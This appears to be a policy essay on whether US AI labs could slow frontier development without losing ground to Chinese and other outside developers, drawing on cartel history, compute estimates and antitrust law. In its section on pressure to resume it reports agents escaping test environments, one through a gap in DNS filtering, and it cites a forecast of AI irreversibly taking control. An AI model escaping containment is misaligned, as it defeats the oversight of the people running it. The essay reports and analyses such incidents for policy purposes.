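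Most of the scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, which can move a lag by a couple of months. MiniMax just misses the count because its M3, which was less than ten months behind the frontier when it came out in June, was a little over a year behind by mid-August. The index doesn't score ByteDance's models, but ByteDance belongs in the count because Stanford ranked its model first in China in March. Amazon also belongs, based on Raschka's December figure. With these two, twelve developers are within a year of the frontier.

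If the five largest American companies agreed to restrain themselves, seven of the twelve developers would be outsiders. If the American government bound every company in the country, five would be outsiders, all of them Chinese. If the Chinese government joined too, none of the twelve would be outsiders, and the closest outsider in the table would be Mistral in France, which was 16 months behind at its last release.

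The largest outsiders are hardly a fringe in capability. In August, Moonshot's K3 scored slightly above the best models from three of the participants, Google, xAI and Meta, although the differences were within the margin of error. Google has since pulled well ahead. Moonshot counts as part of the fringe because it has much less money and far fewer chips than the participants.

The number of Chinese developers also affects how easily anyone could stop them one by one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens in China that take turns in the lead. Dozens is too many if it means developers near the frontier, but the lead does rotate. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the top Chinese spot on Epoch AI's index changed hands nine times among Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. In November 2025, CAISI noted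 how many Chinese companies were reaching the front of the domestic field. Without Moonshot, Alibaba would still have come within a point of K3's score 17 days later. Cutting one company off from chips or American models would therefore prolong a restraint by weeks at most.

A count of finished models can make the outside fringe look too small or too large. It leaves out companies and governments that have the money to build a model but have not tried, and it includes some developers that would do worse without the leaders' models to learn from.

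### What broke the commodity agreements

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed decades of research on cartels. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many collapsed within a year or so and others survived for more than ten. Cheating broke up some of them, though less often than textbook theory would suggest. They concluded that the biggest challenges were entry by outsiders and adjusting the agreement when conditions changed. Cartels that lasted often created barriers to entry themselves, for instance by persuading governments to impose tariffs. Advocates of pacing who also ask for export controls are likewise asking governments to create a barrier to entry.

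Most of Levenstein and Suslow's evidence concerns agreements among private companies rather than governments. Governments made agreements on tin and coffee, and outside producers did much of the damage to both. Oil producers outside OPEC, such as those in the North Sea, are the best-known fringe in a commodity market.

Governments of tin-producing and tin-consuming countries ran a series of International Tin Agreements from 1956. A council in London bought tin when the price was low and limited members' exports. The London price of tin more than doubled between 1975 and 1979. In the late 1970s geologists found a rich deposit at Pitinga in the Brazilian Amazon, and the Brazilian company Paranapanema began mining it about three years later. Brazil, which had not joined the agreement, increased its output from about 8,000 tonnes in 1982 to about 26,000 in 1985, while members were cutting their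 exports by up to 40%.

By 1985 producers outside the agreement mined roughly 40% of the tin produced outside the Communist countries, up from less than a fifth in the mid-1970s. Brazil was one reason, but Bolivia, a large producer, had also refused to join the latest agreement, and smugglers evaded the export limits. The council kept buying tin to hold the price up until it ran out of money in October 1985. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin, and the price later fell by about half. The flood of new supply came about six years after the price rise.

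Coffee had two agreements to limit exports, and more producers stayed outside the second. Nearly every large exporter belonged to the first, the International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas for most of the years between 1963 and 1989. Outside producers were little threat to it, and it failed because its members could not agree on how to divide the quotas. In 1993 a group of producing countries founded a new association without the consuming countries. Its members grew somewhat over 70% of the world's coffee, and in 2000 they agreed to hold back a fifth of their exports.

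Vietnam was the most important outsider. After frosts in Brazil doubled coffee prices in 1994, Vietnamese farmers planted heavily. Coffee trees take about three years to bear their first crop and longer to reach full yield. Here too the response took about six years, with Vietnam's harvest growing from about 3.5 million bags in 1994–95 to nearly 15 million in 2000–01, or from about 4% of the world's crop to 13%. Prices kept falling despite the plan to hold back exports, and the producers abandoned the plan in 2001.

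### A small fringe that moves fast

| | Tin, 1985 | Coffee, 2000–01 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' share | about 40% of output | under 30% of output | about 5% of AI compute, for all Chinese companies |
| Who mattered most | One Brazilian company | Hundreds of thousands of Vietnamese farmers | Five Chinese companies |
| Response of existing producers | Limited by the size of their mines | Limited by the trees they had planted | 3 to 8 months |
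| Response of new producers | About 3 years from discovery to mining | About 3 years from planting to first crop | About 18 months, for the quickest |

The claim that the AI fringe is smaller is mostly right. If the American government bound its own companies, the main outsiders would be Chinese companies, whose share of the world's AI compute is far below the outsiders' share of tin or coffee. There are also few of them, but the tin case suggests that this offers little protection, since much of the decisive new supply came from one company in one region.

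When there are few outsiders, they are also easier to bring into the restraint. All five Chinese companies answer to one government, so a single agreement with Beijing could cover them. Adding one or two more countries to the coffee plan would have helped too, but each of those governments would have had to restrain huge numbers of small farmers.

On the evidence of 2023 to 2026, the AI fringe is faster than the fringe in tin or coffee. The Chinese companies took months to match one of the leaders' capabilities, while new tin and coffee supply took years to arrive. The companies already have chips and staff, a training run takes weeks or months, and the leaders' models help them. A coffee grower with no spare trees has to wait for new ones to grow.

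Comparing existing AI companies with new mines exaggerates the difference, however, because new AI companies take longer than existing ones. DeepSeek was about 18 months old when it released R1 in January 2025, and Thinking Machines was about 17 months old when it released Inkling in July 2026. That is about half the time between the discovery at Pitinga and the first mining there. Both companies were exceptional, since DeepSeek began with a hedge fund's money and chips and Thinking Machines with former OpenAI researchers. Most startups never get near the frontier.

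All these lags come from a race, in which followers could learn from models already on sale. Mythos Preview comes closest to a test of how followers would do under a restraint, without such a model to learn from, because Anthropic kept it from the public. One hundred days after its announcement, K3 was still about four points below it. But other companies were not restraining themselves, and within 16 days of the announcement OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored slightly higher than scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the proprietary models of about September 1. If Raschka's scores rank models roughly as Epoch AI's do, Moonshot had passed the level of Mythos Preview within eight months of its announcement, somewhat sooner than scaling01 forecast. For almost all of that time, Moonshot could study a public model that was about as strong.

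## How long restraint could hold against outsiders

How long a restraint could hold depends on how fast outsiders would advance once the leaders slowed down. Two groups tried to estimate this in 2026, one starting from the lag in capability and the other from compute. Both considered a scenario in which the United States restrains its own developers and China does not join.

### Two estimates

The first is in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written about a week after the July letter. The forecasters put the American lead at 4 to 8 months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. Catching up would take longer than the lead because Chinese developers would have no new American models to distill and fewer American methods to copy. The forecasters give no calculation for the one-year figure, so it is best read as an informed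 judgment. It implies that Chinese developers working alone would move at a third to two thirds of the American speed, since they would take 12 months to cover ground that the Americans covered in 4 to 8.

The second estimate comes from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research nonprofit Forethought. Parrack thinks the United States could slow down without losing its position against China, because he considers its lead of several years in compute more important than its lead of a few months in research. By his figures, the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable.

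Other estimates put the national ratio lower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of the compute and China 12%, a ratio of about 6. An older forecast by the AI Futures Project gave them 75% and 15%, a ratio of 5. The ratio between individual labs matters more for research speed, and it varies widely. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 probably applies to one of China's larger developers, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

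### From compute to speed

Parrack's two figures imply a rule for how research speed depends on compute. If speed grows as compute raised to some power α, then 3.5^α = 1.9, and

α = ln(1.9) / ln(3.5) ≈ 0.51

Research speed grows roughly as the square root of compute, so a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. The returns diminish because researchers can run many experiments at once but often need the result of one before they can design the next.

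To match its rival, the American lab needs 1/3.5, or 29%, of the compute it would normally spend on research. That share does not depend on the exponent α, because labs with equal compute move at equal speed whatever α is. The exponent affects only how much the lab gains or loses by using more or less than 29%.

| Research compute, as a share of the American lab's normal level | Compute relative to the Chinese lab | Speed relative to the Chinese lab |
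|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 57% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 29% | 1 | 1 |
| 17% | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In the second row, the American lab uses twice as much compute for research as its rival and still extends its lead. Parrack suggests this as one option, with the rest of the lab's compute going to safety and security.

The 1.9 figure means that a Chinese lab working alone moves at 53% of the American speed, near the middle of the range implied by the AI Futures Project's figures. The two estimates start from different evidence, so their agreement is mildly reassuring, though both involve a lot of guesswork.

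If Chinese labs had progressed at 53% of the American pace, the gap would have widened by almost six months every year. It has stayed near seven months on average since 2023, so they must have made up the difference by learning from the leaders. An American lab that matches its rival's compute keeps up with the rival's own research, but not with the progress the rival makes by copying.

### Stopping or slowing

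Whether it is better to stop or to slow down turns on that copying. Let L be the lead, measured in months of American progress at full speed. Let p be the pace the Americans choose and w the Chinese pace, both as fractions of full American speed. While w is greater than p, the lead lasts

L / (w − p) months

The outsider then catches up at a capability that the Americans, at full speed, would have reached p·L/(w − p) months after the start. The restraint has delayed that capability by the difference between that time and the time when the outsider catches up.

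The table compares two cases, both assuming that L is 6 months and that w is 0.5 when the Americans have stopped. In one, leaders keep their work so secure that nobody copies it, and w stays at 0.5. In the other, outsiders copy in proportion to what there is to copy, so w rises from 0.5 at a full stop to 1 at full American speed.

| American pace | Lead lasts, no copying | Delay bought, no copying | Lead lasts, with copying | Delay bought, with copying |
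|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 25% | 24 months | 18 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| 40% | 60 months | 36 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| 50% | no end | no limit | 24 months | 12 months |

If outsiders can copy the Americans' work, a slower pace keeps the Americans in front for longer than a full stop but gives the same one-year delay. Without copying, a pace of 40% gives three years. Participants who want more than a year from a restraint that China has not joined should therefore spend heavily on keeping their models and methods from leaking. Parrack thinks frontier labs are not on track to withstand a determined state, and counts the time to improve their security among the main benefits of slowing down. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could have a larger lead at superhuman levels if it paced capability while rushing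 to improve security than if it raced.

The table otherwise assumes that the speed of Chinese progress stays constant, which may make restraint look more durable than it would be. Investors and the Chinese government might put more money into catching up once the leaders had slowed.

### Limit pricing

Economists have studied a similar choice called limit pricing, in which an established firm charges the highest price that still makes entry unprofitable. Joe Bain described it along with his work on barriers to entry. Suppose buyers want 20 million units a year, minus 1 million for each dollar of price, and the firm's cost is $4 a unit while a newcomer's would be $9. The firm's profit is highest at a price of $12, where it earns $64 million a year, but that price attracts a newcomer. If entry takes a year, and competition then pushes the price to $9 and the firm loses half its customers, it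 earns $27.5 million in the second year. If it had charged just under $9 from the start, nobody would have entered, and it would have earned about $55 million each year, which is more in total over the two years.

Stopping development completely is like charging $12. It gains the most time at first but leaves outsiders the largest opening. Developing just fast enough to stay ahead is like charging just under $9, because an outsider that invests billions can expect the leader to still be ahead.

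Later economists criticized the theory because a newcomer should care about the price after it enters, and the established firm can cut its price as soon as a rival appears. A low price today deters entry only if it reveals something about what the firm would do then. Spare capacity is a more convincing deterrent, since a firm with an idle factory can flood the market at little extra cost. The participants' spare compute has the same effect in AI. An American lab doing research on 29% of its normal compute could return to full strength and move almost twice as fast as its rival, so the rival gains little by catching up unless it can do so before the lab reacts.

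The parallel with limit pricing is weaker for outsiders who may not seek a profit, such as governments. It also leaves out growth in capability. A firm can hold a limit price for decades, but a lab that holds a limit pace still builds more capable models every year. That suits Amodei, who wrote in September that under his plan "progress will still seem fast", but not anyone who wants capability to stay below some level for many years.

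### Dividing up the compute

A government that wanted to set the pace of American AI labs could regulate how they use their chips. The AI Futures Project proposes four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The second would set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The third would bar companies from using recent models for AI research, perhaps any model that finished training less than nine months earlier. The fourth would cap the risk each company may run, as judged by independent assessors.

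People outside a company find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, and most projects mix the two. The proposal therefore requires companies to publish the results and most of the code from the compute they set aside for safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors with access similar to employees' would check the compute shares.

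Parrack's square-root rule gives a rough idea of how fast labs would move under these minimums. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would, for an effective total of 10%. Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute on development in 2025. Cutting that to 10%, a factor of six, would slow research to about 40% of its normal speed. This matches the third row of the table above, where the delay is one year or three, depending on copying. The true slowdown would be greater because training runs would also have to shrink.

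Matching the Chinese lab would take 29% of 60%, or about 17% of the American lab's total compute. With 70% still reserved for customers, the American lab could reach that by giving 14% to capability research and 16% to safety. The proposed 25% for safety is therefore more than a limit pace allows.

To illustrate the fourth option, the forecasters suppose that a full-speed race to superhuman AI takes a year and a half and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. They suppose a good regime could cut that risk to about 40% without losing the lead over China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%, so the 40% target translates into a limit of roughly 1% per company per month. These figures are illustrative, but they show why many advocates of restraint would not settle for domestic restraint alone. The forecasters think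 domestic pacing can gain "at most a year or so", while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also defines pacing as shifting resources toward customers, new applications and safety research, but only after a company crosses a threshold for dangerous automation of its own research. Because this version starts later, it would use less of the American lead if the danger never appeared, but it would also leave less time if the danger did appear.

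### Three ways the lead could disappear

Parrack lists three objections to relying on a compute lead. China might pool its chips when the United States could not, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling compute matters because a country needs only one strong developer to match a capability. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares compute to factory equipment, which limits how many products a company can make but does not necessarily stop it from making a good one. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and nine times as much as China, China has about 8%. OpenAI used 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. If OpenAI spent 60% of that on development and China put every chip it had into one project, the two would have about the same research compute. An American lab that had slowed to match a single Chinese rival would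 then move at only about half the speed of the pooled project.

China is unlikely to pool all its chips in one project. They are spread over many sites and run the country's apps and cloud services, and Huawei chips work poorly with Nvidia chips. Pooling half of China's chips would still give one project more compute than any Chinese developer is likely to have now. The American lab could respond by speeding up with the spare compute that makes a limit pace credible, provided the government lets it. American labs would find it harder than China to pool their chips, since a joint project among competitors raises antitrust questions unless the government runs it.

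The failure of export controls would do more lasting damage. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post, cites an IFP projection of the chips each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much compute as China without smuggling, about 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if it sold China some of its best-value chips. If the ratio of the two countries' total stocks of compute eventually reached about two to one, and the gap between labs shrank in proportion, Parrack's figure of 3.5 would fall to about 0.8. The Chinese lab would then do research slightly faster than the American one, even if the American lab ran at full speed.

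The total stock of chips changes more slowly than yearly additions, so existing chips would protect the lead for a while. A government that backs a restraint also decides what its companies may export. IFP recommends that Washington gain time by extending the American lead. It proposes tightening controls on chips and chipmaking machines, tracking where American chips go, and protecting model weights from theft. Anthropic makes a similar case with two scenarios for 2028. In one, Chinese companies catch up because loopholes stayed open. Enforcement costs are modest. Astral Codex Ten puts the budget for policing chip exports at about $50 million a year, less than seven hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

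The third danger is that nobody notices the lead closing in time. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. But someone has to detect the danger first, and the new model then takes time to train. If detection and training each take three months, and outsiders would overtake the halted developers after 12 months, the halt has to end after six. Kimi K3 cut the measured lag from seven months to 4.4 in a day, and outsiders may have better unreleased models.

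A lab that has slowed rather than stopped could restart sooner, because its staff and clusters would still be working on new models. Better monitoring of foreign AI development by intelligence agencies, which IFP proposes, would shorten the time it takes to notice that outsiders are catching up. Neither would help much against a sudden breakthrough, since a lead of four to eight months leaves little room for error.

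### When AI does the research

Parrack argues that a compute lead will be worth more as AI systems take over research. Good human researchers are scarce, and buying more chips does not give a lab more of them. AI researchers run on chips, so a lab with more compute would have more researchers as well as more experiments. In the terms used above, α would rise. If it rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the same 3.5-fold advantage in compute would give 2.4 times the speed, or 3.5 times if returns did not diminish at all.

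There is little evidence yet that this acceleration has begun. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a steeper trend than earlier ones, whereas Epoch AI's independent index showed no acceleration as of August 2026. IFP also considers it possible that full automation would only sustain the current trend, if researchers run short of data or if skill at problems with checkable answers does not carry over to messier ones.

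Even if Parrack is right about the race, automation would shorten the time a halt could hold. The AI Futures Project's one-year estimate assumes roughly today's speed of research. If Chinese developers automated their own research and moved twice as fast, they would catch up with a halted America in about six months. American labs could use their compute lead to go faster still, but the restraint is meant to prevent that.

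The rule against using recent models for research would also weaken American labs' position against Chinese developers, who trail them by 4 to 8 months. If American labs could use only models at least nine months old, Chinese developers would be working with AI assistants one to five months more advanced. American labs would still have more chips to run their assistants on, but they would lose the advantage of better models just when that advantage had begun to matter.

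Parrack adds that if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies, and so field several AI defenders for each AI attacker. That advantage is reassuring if the concern is national security. It helps much less if the aim is to prevent anyone from developing a dangerous capability before it can be controlled, since one outsider is enough to defeat that aim.

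### The pressure to resume

Participants, who own or rent the expensive chips, also bear the costs that keep outsiders away. OpenAI's two halts in 2026 are the best evidence of how a leading developer behaves when it has to stop. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the halt covered only some of the training.

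On September 20, 33 days later, another agent escaped. It was supposed to look up information, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to reach an outside chatbot. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its newest generation of models. It said it would abandon the training run involved, start a new one, and might pause again. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made after the first accident had proved insufficient.

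OpenAI stopped each time because of an immediate fault, with no promise from rivals to stop too, so a company can bear a short halt alone. ChatGPT and the paid service for developers kept running and bringing in revenue throughout. Parrack estimates that OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed runs, forced pauses and a canceled release. He argues from this that a steadier pace might lose no time overall.

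A year-long halt would be harder to sustain. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If 60% of that went to development, as at Anthropic in 2025, each week of a complete halt would leave about $580 million of compute without its intended use. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, the figure would be about $2 billion a month, which the company could cover for a year from the $131 billion it held. Its commitments of about $895 billion would be more difficult to meet. Spread evenly over ten years, they would be about $90 billion a year, more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Anthropic needs to grow to pay them, and so far it has grown by selling better models.

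Participants that have paid for a data center cannot recover that money by resuming training, but they can resume for little more than a tenth of the data center's full yearly cost, by Epoch AI's figures. Members of commodity cartels with idle mines are similarly tempted to restart production. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" because an agreement that collapsed after several years could set off a very fast burst of development.

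Using the chips to serve customers would ease much of this pressure. A company that now uses 40% of its compute for customers would serve 1.75 times as much under the 70% minimum and 2.5 times as much under a full pause. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so customers might use the extra capacity within months. If demand stopped growing because the models had stopped improving, the company would have to cut prices. With a demand elasticity of 1, selling 2.5 times as much would require cutting prices by 60% and would bring in no extra revenue. The company would still save on development, and its existing models would stay competitive for longer.

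Serving more customers could also undo part of the restraint. A company might have an outside firm use its models to generate training data and buy the data back, or store customers' conversations to train on later. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. Cheaper access would also help distillers, unless the participants got better at detecting distillation.

### Who benefits from the barrier

Restraint would probably benefit the companies that are now ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. His objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a limit on capability protects whichever company reached it first.

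Smaller firms already depend on the leaders. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes startups that build applications on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then find the same companies selling competing applications. Ramzanali and Wheeler want a law to stop model providers from giving such rivals worse prices, speed or service. A startup treated badly today can hope to switch to a new model from another developer. Under a restraint, it would have fewer new models to switch to, so such a law would matter more.

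American antitrust law is the most immediate obstacle to an agreement among companies. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason. Courts condemn a few kinds without this weighing, including agreements to limit output. A coordinated pause might count as one, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing products.

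Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on the design. If each company decides for itself to stop, there is no agreement to condemn. In his intermediate case, each company signs separately with a shared auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses when one fails. This would be easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test would still hold back the others' products. A formal pact is the riskiest because the commitments and penalties needed to enforce it are also the evidence a prosecutor would need.

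A court might not accept safety as an excuse either. In a case about professional engineers, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead allows that catastrophic risks might persuade a court to be more lenient, but a company would have to litigate for years to find out, facing triple damages, class actions and suits by individual states.

High entry barriers make an agreement to pause harder to defend in court, because courts weighing an agreement's harms consider whether newcomers could enter and restore competition. If companies defended their pause by showing that outsiders would need billions of dollars and chips they cannot buy, they would also be showing that customers had no alternative supplier.

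Felstead notes that a law ordering companies to stop at a specified capability would remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. He considered such a law unlikely in the near term. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

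Legislators would then have to decide whether to exempt small developers. An exemption would address the complaint that restraint entrenches the leaders, but it would also let small developers build what the law forbids the leaders to build. Thinking Machines, with a fraction of OpenAI's resources, released a model in 2026 that was about nine months behind the frontier.
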